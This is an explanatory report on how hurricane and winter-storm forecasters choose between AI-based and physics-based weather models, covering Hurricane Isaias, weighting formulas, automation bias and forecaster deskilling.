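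A week is also too short to show how people behave once a product is familiar. In 2014 forecasters became faster from day to day as they learned the software, so an early slowdown may disappear with practice. Testbeds may also underestimate automation bias, because a forecaster who knows that a product is experimental and that researchers are watching may check it much more carefully than on an ordinary night shift after a year of good results.

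Forecasters who volunteer for testbeds are probably more curious about new tools than their colleagues, though Karstens and colleagues tried to recruit forecasters with varied experience from different regions. Nobody is hurt if a simulated warning is late, and no official complains about a false alarm, so forecasters may be more willing than they would be at work to rely on a new product, or to override it for the sake of the experiment.

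The most common weakness in these evaluations is that they rely on ratings instead of measuring performance, as with StormScope and OpenSnow's model. Researchers could replay archived storms with and without the product, including some where it failed, and count how often forecasters corrected a bad forecast and how often they made a good one worse.

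## What do forecasters do when learned and physics-based models disagree?

Forecasters in a testbed can judge two conflicting products the next morning, when they know what the weather did, but forecasters on shift have to choose beforehand. In October 2026 the US National Hurricane Center had about three days to choose between forecasts for Hurricane Isaias. Learned models predicted that it would move towards Alabama and the Florida Panhandle, while physics-based models predicted a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore further west, in Louisiana or Mississippi.

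### Hurricane Isaias, forecast by forecast

The Center began forecasting the storm on Tuesday 6 October, when it was a tropical depression in the southwestern Gulf with winds of 35 mph (55 km/h). In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026), forecasters expected it to become a hurricane by Thursday. The table shows how the official forecast changed. The entries for 7 October come from Geo News' *Florida declares state of emergency for 25 counties as tropical storm Isaias* (2026) and EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), and the entry for 8 October comes from the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026).

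| Time (US Central) | Official forecast |
|---|---|
| 6 October, 4 p.m. | Hurricane on Thursday, near the northern Gulf Coast on Friday |
| 7 October, 4 a.m. | Landfall near Mobile Bay, Alabama, late Friday or on Saturday morning; winds could reach 110 mph |
| 7 October, 10 a.m. | Track further east, but still west of GDMI and HCCA |
| 7 October, 10 p.m. | Track gives GDMI and HCCA more weight than other aids |
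| 8 October, 4 a.m. | Landfall near the Alabama–Florida border on Friday evening; peak winds of 110 mph |
| Outcome | Landfall near Destin, Florida, at 8:30 p.m. on Friday 9 October, with winds of 105 mph |

WLRN's *Tropical Depression 9 could become season’s first hurricane, threatening Gulf Coast* (2026) reproduces a post by Andy Hazelton, a hurricane researcher, who noticed that, early on, the physics-based GFS predicted a much stronger and faster storm once it took in data from a NOAA research jet. Part of the GFS's error therefore seems to have come from its starting analysis. An error of that kind can't explain the split between ECMWF's two ensembles, because they start from the same analysis. The learned ensemble predicted the track much better than the physics-based one, so the difference probably arose in how each computed the forecast from that analysis.

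Papin wrote the discussion for 8 October while the two groups still disagreed. He explained that high pressure building westward from near the Bahamas and a trough of low pressure strengthening over Texas would together turn Isaias to the northeast and then north. This explains the turn, but it gives no physical reason to prefer the eastern track to the western one. Papin leaned towards GDMI and HCCA because they had been the Center's best-performing track aids that year.

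The intensity forecast had more physical evidence behind it. Aircraft had found Isaias strengthening despite about 20 knots of wind shear, a change of wind with height that tends to tilt and weaken a hurricane. The water was 30°C, and the shear was unlikely to increase much for another day. Papin therefore forecast winds near the top of the guidance, close to HCCA and GDMI, followed by some weakening as the shear rose to 40 or 50 knots just before landfall. The forecaster could check the intensity guidance against the aircraft measurements, which was not yet possible for the turn, still a day away.

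### Did the Center simply follow Google DeepMind?

*Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, a CNN story on KSL from before landfall, says forecasters closely matched Google DeepMind's model from the time the storm formed. EconoTimes' account of the track on 7 October seems to contradict this, but the description is fair for intensity, which is CNN's main example. The Center forecast a category 2 hurricane from the first advisory, when most physics-based models predicted a weaker storm.

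Forecasters moved the official track towards the learned model's in stages. Their track of 8 October still crossed the coast roughly 100 km west of Destin. Google DeepMind claims that its landfall forecasts were accurate to within 60 km for the last three days, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). If that is right, less than two days before landfall the official track was still some way west of the learned model's.

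Forecasters also allowed for the possibility that the eastern track was wrong. On 8 October the hurricane warning covered more than 300 km of coast, from Ocean Springs in Mississippi to well east of Destin, and the storm surge warning began at the mouth of the Mississippi River. If the Center had relied on one model, it could have left out much of the western part of that coast.

Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told CNN that the physics-based models had been inconsistent from run to run, while the learned guidance had been steadier and had proved reliable so far. He also said that the training data mattered, and that the Center had worked with Google to train Google's model on the Center's best-track records. CNN adds that forecasters used to raise a storm's predicted peak in steps as it grew, but seem to have stopped. Learned models can't be the whole reason, because Brennan also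 cited bold intensity forecasts for Helene and Milton in 2024, before the Center used learned models in operations.

### How the two groups of models did

*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports a preliminary comparison by HurriLab, a weather technology company. Google DeepMind's ensembles had the best track forecasts, followed by the learned ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA. The physics-based ensembles from both centres ranked third by a wide margin, with track errors more than double the five-year average.

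HurriLab used the fair energy score, for which lower is better. The score is the average distance between the ensemble members' predicted positions and the storm's real position, minus half the average distance between the members. If every member puts the storm in the same place, 100 km from its real position, the score is 100. If the members average 100 km from the real position and 120 km from one another, the score is 40. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the members agree on a wrong position. "Fair" means that the calculation removes the advantage a larger ensemble would otherwise have.

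The physics-based ensembles also predicted that Isaias would come ashore at least 24 hours later than it did, while Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The positions in the official forecast of 8 October imply a landfall at about 9:30 p.m. on Friday, an hour after the real one. The Center was already issuing warnings by 10 p.m. on 7 October, about 46 hours before landfall. If forecasters had accepted the slower timing and waited until the storm seemed 46 hours away, people would have had less than a day's warning.

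HurriLab has a stake in the comparison because its founder, Wallace Hogsett, led the Center's adoption of learned models before he left to start the company in June 2026. But the errors in landfall time and place are large enough that a different scoring method probably wouldn't change which group did better.

The official forecast beat the learned model on intensity. According to Infobae, Brennan said the Center was 20 to 40% more accurate than Google DeepMind's model for Isaias. The figure probably comes from his NPR interview, which EconoTimes cites for the same comparison without giving a number. Neither outlet says which lead times he meant. Isaias lasted less than four days as a tropical cyclone, so there were only about 14 official forecasts to score, and fewer at longer range. If the model's average error was 12 knots, a 20 to 40% advantage would be about 2 to 5 knots. The Center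 records winds in steps of 5 knots, so the advantage could be real but close to the limit of what anyone can measure.

Everyone had difficulty forecasting Isaias's strength at landfall. On 7 October Brennan warned that it could arrive as a major hurricane, meaning category 3 or higher, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Tropical Storm Isaias forecast to hit US Gulf Coast as hurricane* (2026). A day later the official forecast predicted it would weaken to a minimal category 1 by landfall, according to WWNO's *Hurricane Isaias, the 1st hurricane of the 2026 season* (2026). Isaias reached category 3 offshore, with winds of 193 km/h (120 mph), and came ashore as a category 2.

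### What a forecaster can do about a disagreement

Suppose a learned model predicts that a storm will make landfall 240 km east of a physics-based model's prediction. A forecaster who picks the learned model gets the full benefit if it is right, but loses any useful information in the other forecast. Averaging the two puts landfall 120 km from each. This limits the worst error, which is why averages do so well over a season. But if the storm will either catch a passing trough and turn early or miss it and carry on, one of the two models will be nearly right and landfall near the midpoint is unlikely.

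Weighting the models by past performance moves the forecast towards the better one, say to 180 km east of the physics-based landfall. The forecaster could also move the forecast only part of the way and wait for the next run, but people on the coast may need that time. A forecaster who has no good reason to prefer either model can widen the stated uncertainty. Early on 7 October the Center's forecasters did this in words, writing that confidence in the track was below average because the models were so spread out. A wide range reflects the uncertainty honestly, but it means more people are asked to prepare for a storm that will miss them.

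Forecasters can combine these choices, as they did for Isaias. They gave more weight to the better aids, shifted the track in stages and warned a long stretch of coast. They also timed the watches using the faster, stronger forecasts on the eastern side, even while the official track lay further west. This seems sensible, because the best track and the best time to alert people need not come from the same model, and a watch issued a day early does much less harm than one issued a day late.

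### The Hurricane Center's practice

The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, an interview from before he left, describes how the National Hurricane Center brings in a new model. Forecasters and outside partners verify and test the model before anyone uses it for operational decisions. They then evaluate how it performs in different situations before adding it to their other forecasting aids. Hogsett said that 2024 and 2025 were mostly about learning and building trust. He gave no score that a model must reach and no fixed weight for it afterwards, which leaves much to the forecaster on duty.

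Forecasters at the Center began using learned models in operations in late June 2025, and Google DeepMind's model entered some of the consensus aids for track and intensity in 2026, according to Dan Brown, who heads the Center's hurricane specialists (AFP, carried by The Straits Times in November). In the model's first season, forecasters had to decide for themselves how far to move their forecasts towards its output, but a program now makes part of that adjustment before they begin.

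In August 2026, Blake and Evans moved the forecast track of a weakening Pacific storm south, closest to Google DeepMind's ensemble mean (*Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 10*, 2026). They also had a physical reason for the change, because a weakening storm becomes shallower and follows the winds near the surface. When a physical argument like this supports a learned model's forecast, the forecaster can rely on more than the model's past accuracy.

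Hogsett also said that over many storms the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. The Center's figures for Atlantic tracks in 2025 no longer support that claim for forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead. If forecasters still believe it, they will give the best model too little weight.

### How much weight each model deserves

The best weight has an exact formula in a simple case. Two forecasts of a storm's east–west position have no bias and typical errors of size s₁ and s₂ (strictly, root-mean-square errors). The correlation between their errors, r, is 1 if they always miss together and in proportion, and 0 if their misses are unrelated. Giving the first forecast the weight w₁ and the second the rest produces a combined forecast whose mean squared error is:

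w₁²s₁² + (1 − w₁)²s₂² + 2w₁(1 − w₁)r s₁s₂

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

w₁ = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

With errors of 60 km and 90 km and a correlation of 0.3, the better model gets a weight of 0.77, and the combined error is 56 km. This is only a little less than the better model's own error. A plain average of the two does worse than the better model alone, at 61 km. The correlation matters a lot, as the same two models show:

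| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the better model | Error with that weight | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50 km | 54 km |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 56 km | 61 km |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 59 km | 65 km |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 60 km | 69 km |

When the correlation between the two models' errors (r) reaches the ratio of their typical errors (s₁/s₂, here 0.67), the worse model adds nothing and the forecaster should ignore it. Below that point, even a much worse model is of some use. Hogsett thinks learned and physics-based models make different types of error, which would mean that r is low. That is the best argument for keeping the physics-based models in the blend.

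Figures from 2025 suggest how far forecasters could reasonably have leaned towards GDMI when Isaias formed. At 72 hours, its average Atlantic track error was 123 km, compared with 190 km for ECMWF's physics-based model. The formula uses a slightly different measure of error, but the ratio of these averages is a fair substitute. If the correlation r between the two models' errors were 0.3, GDMI's weight should be 0.78, and if r were 0.5, it should be 0.88. Above about 0.65, the physics-based model would add nothing. Unless the errors were almost unrelated, a forecaster with only these two models should therefore have put the track at least three-quarters of the way towards GDMI's, and could have known this before the storm's outcome was clear.

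### Why the right weight is hard to know

The formula assumes the errors are known, but forecasters have to estimate them from past storms. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reports that the model had the best track and intensity forecasts for the storm's first three days. Forecasters had been using it for only two months by then, in late August 2025. With ten independent cases, the estimate of a model's error is uncertain by about a quarter. A model whose true error is 60 km could easily be estimated at 74 km, and one whose true error is 90 km could be estimated at 69 km. A forecaster who then mistook the worse model for the better and swapped their weights would have a combined error of 74 km, compared with 61 km for a plain average. Plain averages are seldom the best choice, but they are popular because they avoid this mistake.

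Developers also keep changing the models. Local 10 noted that by September 2026 Google was showing forecasts from an experimental 64-member ensemble called WeatherNext 3. In HurriLab's comparison, all the current versions performed about equally well on Isaias. That is reassuring about the new version, but one storm is little evidence for trusting it as much as the old one.

The best weight for a model can also depend on the weather. Brown thinks learned models are good at quickly picking up shifts in complex steering patterns. If he is right, GDMI deserved more weight for Isaias than its seasonal average implies, and it may deserve less for a storm on a simple, steady path where every model does well. A forecaster could check this by grouping past storms by steering pattern, but each group would contain very few storms.

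Agreement among learned models is easy to overrate because their errors may be related. Three learned models that all forecast that a hurricane will head for Florida may be little better evidence than one. The hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross told the South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026) that Google DeepMind's model and most other learned models start from ECMWF's analysis. NOAA's AIGFS is also a Google DeepMind model that has been trained further. If three equally good models have errors that correlate at 0.8, averaging them reduces the error by only 7%, compared with 42% if their errors were unrelated.

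The consensus aids add a similar complication. When the plain track consensus averages six aids including GDMI, a forecaster who takes the midpoint between that consensus and GDMI gives GDMI a weight of 58%, not 50%. The forecaster may want to give GDMI the extra weight, but should know that the midpoint does so.

### Good at track, poor at intensity

A model needs a separate weight for each part of the forecast, because it can be good at one part and bad at another. ECMWF's learned model is the clearest example, with accurate tracks but almost no skill on wind speed in 2025. A forecaster might reasonably give such a model a large weight for the track and none for the winds.

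Correcting the winds would be better than ignoring them, but this works only if the error follows a consistent pattern. If a model always shows 60% of a storm's real wind speed, it gives 30 knots for a 50-knot storm and 78 knots for a 130-knot hurricane. Adding 20 knots corrects the first forecast but leaves the second 32 knots too low, so the forecaster has to know that the error grows with the storm's wind speed.

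Taking the track from one model and the winds from another can also produce a physically inconsistent storm, because a storm's depth affects which winds steer it. The physics-based models forecast a weaker, slower and more westerly Isaias, and a single error may have caused all three differences. But ECMWF's learned model can forecast a storm's track well even when it gets the winds wrong, so a forecaster can't reject its track just because its storm looks too weak.

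### When the learned model is wrong

Google DeepMind's model has had failures too. According to Infobae, Brennan said that it did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific in 2026, and that the Center regularly shares such observations with the company so that it can correct the errors. A forecaster who always trusted the learned model because its eastern track was better for Isaias would also have trusted its poor track for Simon.

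A less clear case came in September. Lowry (2026) reported in *New Area to Watch Over the Middle Atlantic this Week* that Google DeepMind's ensemble suggested a system in the open Atlantic could become the season's first hurricane, while physics-based models gave less support to that forecast. No Atlantic hurricane formed until Isaias on 7 October, according to the season timeline in *Talking the Tropics w/Mike* (Buresh, 2026). The physics-based models were closer to what happened, but the ensemble did not necessarily fail. If, for example, 30% of its members produced a hurricane, it was still most likely that none would form. Only a count over many such forecasts could show whether hurricanes form about 30% of the time.

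Simon is the more useful case for deciding when to depart from GDMI, if forecasters can work out what was unusual about it. They would need to compare its steering pattern, starting analysis and ensemble spread with those of storms the model forecast well. A wide spread before the forecast went wrong would be a warning sign they could use again. If the ensemble was tightly clustered around the wrong track, forecasters could have found reason to doubt it only in other models or their own diagnosis.

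## When do forecasters follow the models too closely?

Forecasters can catch a learned model's poor forecast, such as GDMI's for Hurricane Simon, only if they keep checking the model against other evidence. People tend to check an aid less after it has been right for a long time, and this is how automation bias usually begins. The bias can lead to what psychologists call an error of commission, as when a forecaster predicts 60 cm of snow because the model does, even though satellite images show the storm further offshore than the model does. It can also lead to an error of omission, as when a forecaster misses a storm that the model never developed.

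### How the bias arises

It is partly reasonable for forecasters to check the guidance less as it improves. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes a shift. If the guidance is badly wrong on one shift in ten, a forecaster does a little over three hours of checking for each bad error. If the guidance improves and is badly wrong on only one shift in 100, that rises to about 33 hours. A forecaster who stops checking at that point may notice no difference for months.

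Anchoring, the tendency to start from the first number one sees and adjust it too little, adds to the problem. A forecaster whose own diagnosis points to 20 cm of snow might settle on 40 cm after seeing a model forecast of 50 cm, and on 13 cm after seeing one of 10 cm. Some movement towards the model is right, because its forecast contains information that the forecaster lacks. Anchoring moves the forecaster further than the model's record justifies, and the forecaster can't feel how much of the movement is excess.

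Time pressure makes both worse, since a hurried forecaster skips the checks that seem least likely to find anything. Agreeing with the guidance is also safer for a forecaster's reputation. A forecaster who followed it and was wrong can point out that the models missed the storm too, rather than having to defend the decision alone. This incentive is plausible but hard to measure, because few forecasters would give it as their reason.

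### What the experiments measured

*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It was right on 88 events, failed to announce six and was wrong on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

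The table gives the average number of correct responses. The last figure for the wrong recommendations is calculated from the totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it failed. But obeying the aid every time would have given 88 correct responses out of 100, so the students' own vigilance added less than one more. Almost a quarter of them followed the aid all six times it was wrong. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what the aid misses, and it probably isn't if the six events are blizzards.

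The same students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it too much even though their estimate showed too little trust in it. Asking forecasters to rate a product could therefore miss over-reliance completely. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working with a second person made no significant difference, and neither did the word "Verify" on the screen or an instruction that students must verify the aid's advice. Training that explained automation bias helped somewhat. Students who had it followed 2.6 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events, where they had no recommendation to check.

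In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, in teams and individually, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result suggests that training can still reduce part of it. The review also linked poor monitoring of automation to handling several tasks at once, as forecasters often do during a storm.

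Automation bias persists with newer software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites recent research on this bias in AI decision support as well as the older experiments. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their experience. Studies using aircraft simulations or mammograms cannot establish how strongly the bias affects forecasters who use learned weather models.

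Skitka's students had gauges that were never wrong, so following the aid when a gauge contradicted it was plainly a mistake. Forecasters have no such gauge, since the satellite image may be ambiguous and the model that disagrees may be the one that is wrong. A forecast bust is evidence of over-reliance only if, before the deadline, the forecaster had information that pointed the other way and a good reason to give it weight.

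### Three snowstorms

The storm of 24–26 January 2000 brought heavy snow to parts of the eastern United States, including more than 20 inches (51 cm) around Raleigh, North Carolina. According to Dave Jones, a television meteorologist quoted by NASA Earth Observatory, model runs from 19 to 22 January had suggested a major East Coast storm, but those from 23 January and early 24 January did not. *NCEP short-range model guidance* (Manikin and Rogers, 2001) reports that the American short-range models forecast the heaviest precipitation east of several big cities, which got a few hours' warning or none.

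Forecasters had contrary evidence in the earlier runs, but newer runs are usually better, so preferring them was reasonable. Manikin and Rogers add that disagreement among the models made the threat harder to assess. Stronger evidence came only once the storm had begun. According to the North Carolina State Climate Office, snow and ice began falling further west than expected, and the Weather Service's Raleigh office scrambled to respond.

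In *Mesoscale predictability of the "surprise" snowstorm of 24-25 January 2000*, Zhang, Snyder and Rotunno later forecast the storm well using a finer grid and observations that had been available in real time. The storm was therefore predictable in principle, but forecasters on shift had no such model run and could hardly have produced the same forecast by hand. Until the last few hours, this looks more like a failure of the guidance than of the forecasters.

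The New York blizzard of 26–27 December 2010 is a better example of forecasters discounting evidence they had. Kocin, Uccellini and colleagues, in *The Blizzard of 25-27 December 2010*, call ECMWF's model the forecasters' "model of choice". On 23 and 24 December, its forecasts kept the storm too far offshore to bring New York much snow. The GFS run of 1200 UTC on 24 December moved the storm close to the coast and predicted heavy snow for the city, and many members of the American ensembles shifted the same way.

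Forecasters at the national centre now called the Weather Prediction Center were not convinced. Their next two snow forecasts showed a threat only to eastern New England, although by the second, ECMWF's model had also moved the storm west. On Christmas morning, about 36 hours before the heaviest snow fell, they first forecast substantial snow for New York. The blizzard warning followed that afternoon, 14 hours before the storm began. The storm brought 20 to 30 inches (50 to 75 cm) of snow, and the city later blamed its poor response partly on sudden changes in the forecast.

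The forecasters had good reasons for doubt at the first of those decisions. The GFS track was well west of many other models' tracks, and the same run predicted too much snow for Washington. Kocin and colleagues also found faulty observations in the starting analyses, including those from a ship that had reported calm winds since 20 December, though they could not say how much harm these did. It was reasonable to lean towards ECMWF, but not to leave New York out of the threatened area altogether. The second decision is harder to defend, because most of those reasons had gone by then. Kocin and colleagues' frankness on this point is more convincing because they worked for the service whose forecasts they were reviewing.

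Four years later, forecasters made the opposite mistake for the same city. The Weather Service's New York office predicted 20 to 30 inches of snow for 27 January 2015, as The Daily Beast's *Why #BlizzardOf2015 Was a Bust* (2015) reported, and officials closed the subway. By 7 a.m. Central Park had 7.9 inches (20 cm). The storm had passed 50 to 75 miles (80 to 120 km) from its predicted track, according to Insurance Journal's *New York City Blizzard Proves Dud as Weather Forecasters Miss Mark* (2015), and 24 inches fell in a Long Island town 85 miles east of the park.

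The GFS had put the storm further east, but forecasters seem to have favoured ECMWF's model, which had become famous for its forecast of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Louis Uccellini, co-author of the 2010 review and by then the Weather Service's director, told Climate Central that the GFS had recently been upgraded. Forecasters had not yet learned its quirks in their own areas, so they relied on models they knew. This habit is sensible, but it can lead forecasters to disregard a model just after it has been improved.

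ECMWF's own ensemble contained a warning too. On 25 January, it gave New York a probability of more than 80% of at least 30 mm of precipitation, roughly a foot of snow. In later runs this fell to 60% and then 40%, while the probability for Boston rose. At 40%, 20 to 30 inches of snow was no longer the most likely outcome for New York. Saslo, Grumm and Greybush (2017) found in *Assessing the Ensemble Predictability of Precipitation Forecasts* that the errors that followed justified the ensembles' wide spread. Forecasters therefore had usable evidence against a confident forecast, some of it from the centre they trusted most.

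Closing the subway may still have been right. If being caught unprepared costs a city five times as much as preparing for nothing, it should prepare whenever the chance of heavy snow is above 20%. The mistake was to present a large risk of heavy snow as the amount to expect.

### Hurricane Otis

Otis struck Acapulco, Mexico, on 25 October 2023 as a category 5 hurricane with winds of 140 knots (259 km/h) and killed at least 52 people. Its winds had risen by 90 knots in 21 hours. *Hurricane Otis* (Reinhart and Reinhart, 2024), the National Hurricane Center's official review, concludes that neither the forecasters nor their guidance predicted this rapid strengthening. The output of some global models had even indicated that the storm might dissipate.

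The table compares average errors on the same set of forecasts, with only nine at 24 hours and six at 48 hours. The baseline is the Center's usual one.

| | Track, 24 h (nautical miles) | Track, 48 h (nautical miles) | Intensity, 24 h (knots) | Intensity, 48 h (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 59.6 | 135.5 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
| Plain consensus | 69.6 | 149.2 | 36.0 | 55.8 |
| GFS | 94.0 | 240.8 | 41.3 | 62.7 |
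| ECMWF | 27.9 | 63.2 | 36.6 | 56.5 |
| Baseline | 46.9 | 86.9 | 27.2 | 30.0 |

The official intensity forecasts had very large errors, but at 24 hours their error was 24% smaller than that of the plain consensus. Forecasters had departed from the guidance in the right direction, though not nearly far enough. On the morning of 24 October, the National Hurricane Center set its intensity forecast above most of the models. Its forecasters noted in their discussion that the statistical indices gave a higher than normal probability of rapid intensification, and that they might raise the forecast further later in the day. This signal was too weak to count as a missed warning because, according to the official review, the indices still did not indicate that rapid intensification was likely.

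The remark about further adjustments could be a sign of anchoring. If the forecasters thought their next change was more likely to be upward than downward, their forecast was already below their best estimate. But correcting for that would probably have added only a few knots, and the forecast was too low by several times that amount.

The decisive evidence came from an aircraft that reached the eye at about 1900 UTC, less than 12 hours before landfall, and found winds near 110 knots. Satellite estimates for an hour earlier had ranged from 60 to 90 knots. The National Hurricane Center immediately raised its forecast to category 4, again above the models. People in Acapulco had been under a hurricane warning since that morning, but they expected a much weaker storm. Mike Brennan, the Center's director, told Axios for *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023)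 that the difference in impact was large. Otis's intensity was close to unknowable until the aircraft arrived.

The track forecast is less clear-cut. ECMWF's model consistently predicted that Otis would move towards Acapulco, and its track error was less than half that of the official forecast. The GFS predicted a weak storm drifting offshore, and hurricane models related to the GFS also had large errors. Forecasters who gave extra weight to the agreement among those models would have been counting much the same mistake several times. But forecasters had no obvious way to know in advance that ECMWF's track would be right, and its wind forecasts were also far too weak.

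### Hindsight and the successes nobody reviews

Weather services review failed forecasts, which gives a distorted picture of how well forecasters choose between models. Suppose two leading models disagree about 20 snowstorms, and forecasters always follow the one with the better reputation. It is right 14 times. The six failures lead to official reviews, and in each case forecasters had rejected the model that was right. Someone who read only those reviews would conclude that forecasters should have followed the other model, even though it was wrong 14 times.

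Kocin and colleagues describe some of the successes missing from the record. In the winter before the 2010 blizzard, the models had forecast major storms consistently five to eight days ahead. Forecasters who relied on them did well, which gave them less reason to expect a storm on which the models would disagree until the last two days. The 2010 and 2015 storms are in the record because forecasters favoured ECMWF and were wrong, so these two cases don't show that the GFS is the better model for snow in New York.

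Hindsight also makes contrary evidence look clearer than it was. If an index raises the estimated chance of rapid intensification from 10% to 20%, a forecaster who ignores it and predicts no rapid intensification will be right four times in five. When a storm does intensify rapidly, the index looks in hindsight like a warning that the forecaster missed.

A weather service could get much better evidence from its archive. It could list every case in which two leading models differed by more than a fixed amount, record which one the official forecast favoured, and only then look up what happened. The list would include successful forecasts that drew little attention, and it would show whether forecasters switched models at the right times or simply kept to their favourite.

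### Does the official hurricane forecast follow the GFS?

In Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), Michael Lowry writes that the Hurricane Center's official errors usually rise and fall with those of the GFS because the center consults that model so heavily. This pattern did not hold in 2025, when, according to preliminary figures, the GFS had its largest five-day Atlantic track error in 20 years while the official errors were below their five-year average. For Hurricane Melissa, the five-day error of the GFS averaged about 500 miles (800 km).

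Lowry thinks Google DeepMind's model probably made the difference. Ordinary monitoring may also have helped, because forecasters noticed early in the season how badly the GFS was doing and gave it less weight. They also had ECMWF's ensembles.

The general claim is plausible, but Lowry does not present a year-by-year comparison to support it. Official and GFS errors could rise together because some seasons are hard to forecast. The better test would use seasons when the GFS did unusually badly compared with other models. If the official forecast also got worse relative to the baseline in those seasons, forecasters were probably relying on the GFS too much. Otis fits that pattern for track, since the official error was larger than the baseline's and fell between the ECMWF and GFS errors. But Otis is only one storm, and the plain consensus did worse than the forecasters.

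### Trusting good guidance too little

Forecasters can also lose accuracy by rejecting guidance they should trust. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. They seem to have forgiven the human's errors more easily than the model's.

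Experiments with automated aids also suggest that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of successes does. A forecaster could therefore gradually check the model too little over a good year, then trust it too little after one badly forecast storm. Trusting it too little can make later forecasts noticeably worse. For the earlier pair of models, with typical errors of 60 km and 90 km and a correlation of 0.3, the combined error is smallest, at 56 km, when the better model gets a weight of 0.77. If a forecaster cuts that weight to 0.40 after a bad forecast, the combined error rises to 65 km and stays there until the forecaster raises the weight again.

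Evidence from forecast desks shows that forecasters do lose accuracy by departing from models, but it seldom shows why they departed. Official Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 were less accurate than GDMI's at most lead times, and the Weather Prediction Center's edited temperatures for days five to seven were less accurate than ECMWF's bias-corrected ensemble. Aversion to the model may explain some of these departures, but so may caution about a new model or confidence in a wrong diagnosis. Each cause calls for a different remedy. A forecaster who dislikes the model needs to see its record beside their own, while one who diagnoses badly needs practice at diagnosis.

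When models disagree, a forecaster who relies too much on one usually relies too little on another, as happened in the snowstorms of 2010 and 2015. Telling forecasters to trust models less would not have helped in either case, because the better forecast also came from a model. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of AI in national security decisions, notes that most evidence about both automation bias and algorithm aversion comes from small American samples. That evidence is a poor basis for guessing whether weather forecasters more often trust models too much or too little.

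### Over-reliance on learned models

None of these busts involved a learned model. Hurricane Simon in 2026 may be a case where forecasters followed one too closely. GDMI forecast the storm's track poorly, but a review would still have to establish how closely the official track followed GDMI, and whether other guidance or observations gave forecasters a reason to depart from it.

The conditions for over-reliance exist. GDMI predicted tracks well in 2025 and 2026, so a forecaster who checks it will usually find nothing wrong. Some of the interviewed forecasters also mistakenly believed that learned models correct their own errors as they run, and Lowry's article repeats this mistake.

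Forecasters' break with the GFS in 2025 may therefore be a smaller change than it looks. They may have become better at noticing when any model is failing, or they may have started to depend on a better model. The errors in the official forecasts would be the same in either case until GDMI has a bad season.

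## Are forecasters losing the skill to diagnose the weather?

Automation bias and deskilling can lead to the same bad forecast. A forecaster with automation bias could have spotted the model's error but did not look for it, whereas a deskilled forecaster looks and fails to recognise it. Forecasters who have stopped checking can resume immediately, but may need years to rebuild a lost skill. Meteorologists have warned about forecasters' skills for half a century, often without separating the two problems.

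### Snellman's warning

Snellman, head of scientific services in the US National Weather Service's western region, used the term "meteorological cancer" in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977). He meant that forecasters were slowly giving up their own input. A forecaster could come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using his knowledge of meteorology, and many did. The term described forecasters not using their knowledge, which they had not necessarily lost.

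Snellman partly blamed forecasters' incentives. Those who departed from the guidance were usually criticized when they were wrong but seldom praised when they were right. Some managers also wanted to confine forecasters to the first few hours of the forecast and leave the rest to the computer. Snellman's preface to *The Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970s* (1969) had already mentioned forecasters' concern about their future role.

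Snellman admitted that he had only thin evidence that forecasts were suffering. The national centre's 30-hour surface charts, which forecasters prepared with help from models, had stopped improving after 1969. He thought forecasters might have become so impressed with the models that they contributed less. But the models had not improved much since 1966 either, and he suspected that both explanations were partly true. In Chicago, forecasts had become slightly less accurate over six years and then recovered. He called the decline a possible symptom too, though he joked that his leaving the office in 1951 could equally explain an earlier improvement there.

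A programme in his own region produced stronger evidence, but it suggests that forecasters had not lost their skill. From December 1975 the regional headquarters compared each office's rain probabilities with MOS, the statistical guidance of the time, and sent every office a weekly ranking. Forecasters' lead over MOS had been narrowing since MOS came into routine use in 1972. That winter the lead widened, and beyond the first forecast period it was larger than ever before. People don't recover a lost ability within weeks of being ranked, so unless the winter happened to suit them, the forecasters still had the skill and had not been using all of it.

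The forecasters were also better than MOS at predicting low cloud at airports. At 16 airports from March to September 1976, they correctly forecast 28% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet (about 300 m), compared with 11% for MOS. These figures don't count false alarms, but Snellman was confident that the forecasters were better. The two were about equal on the Weather Service's standard score.

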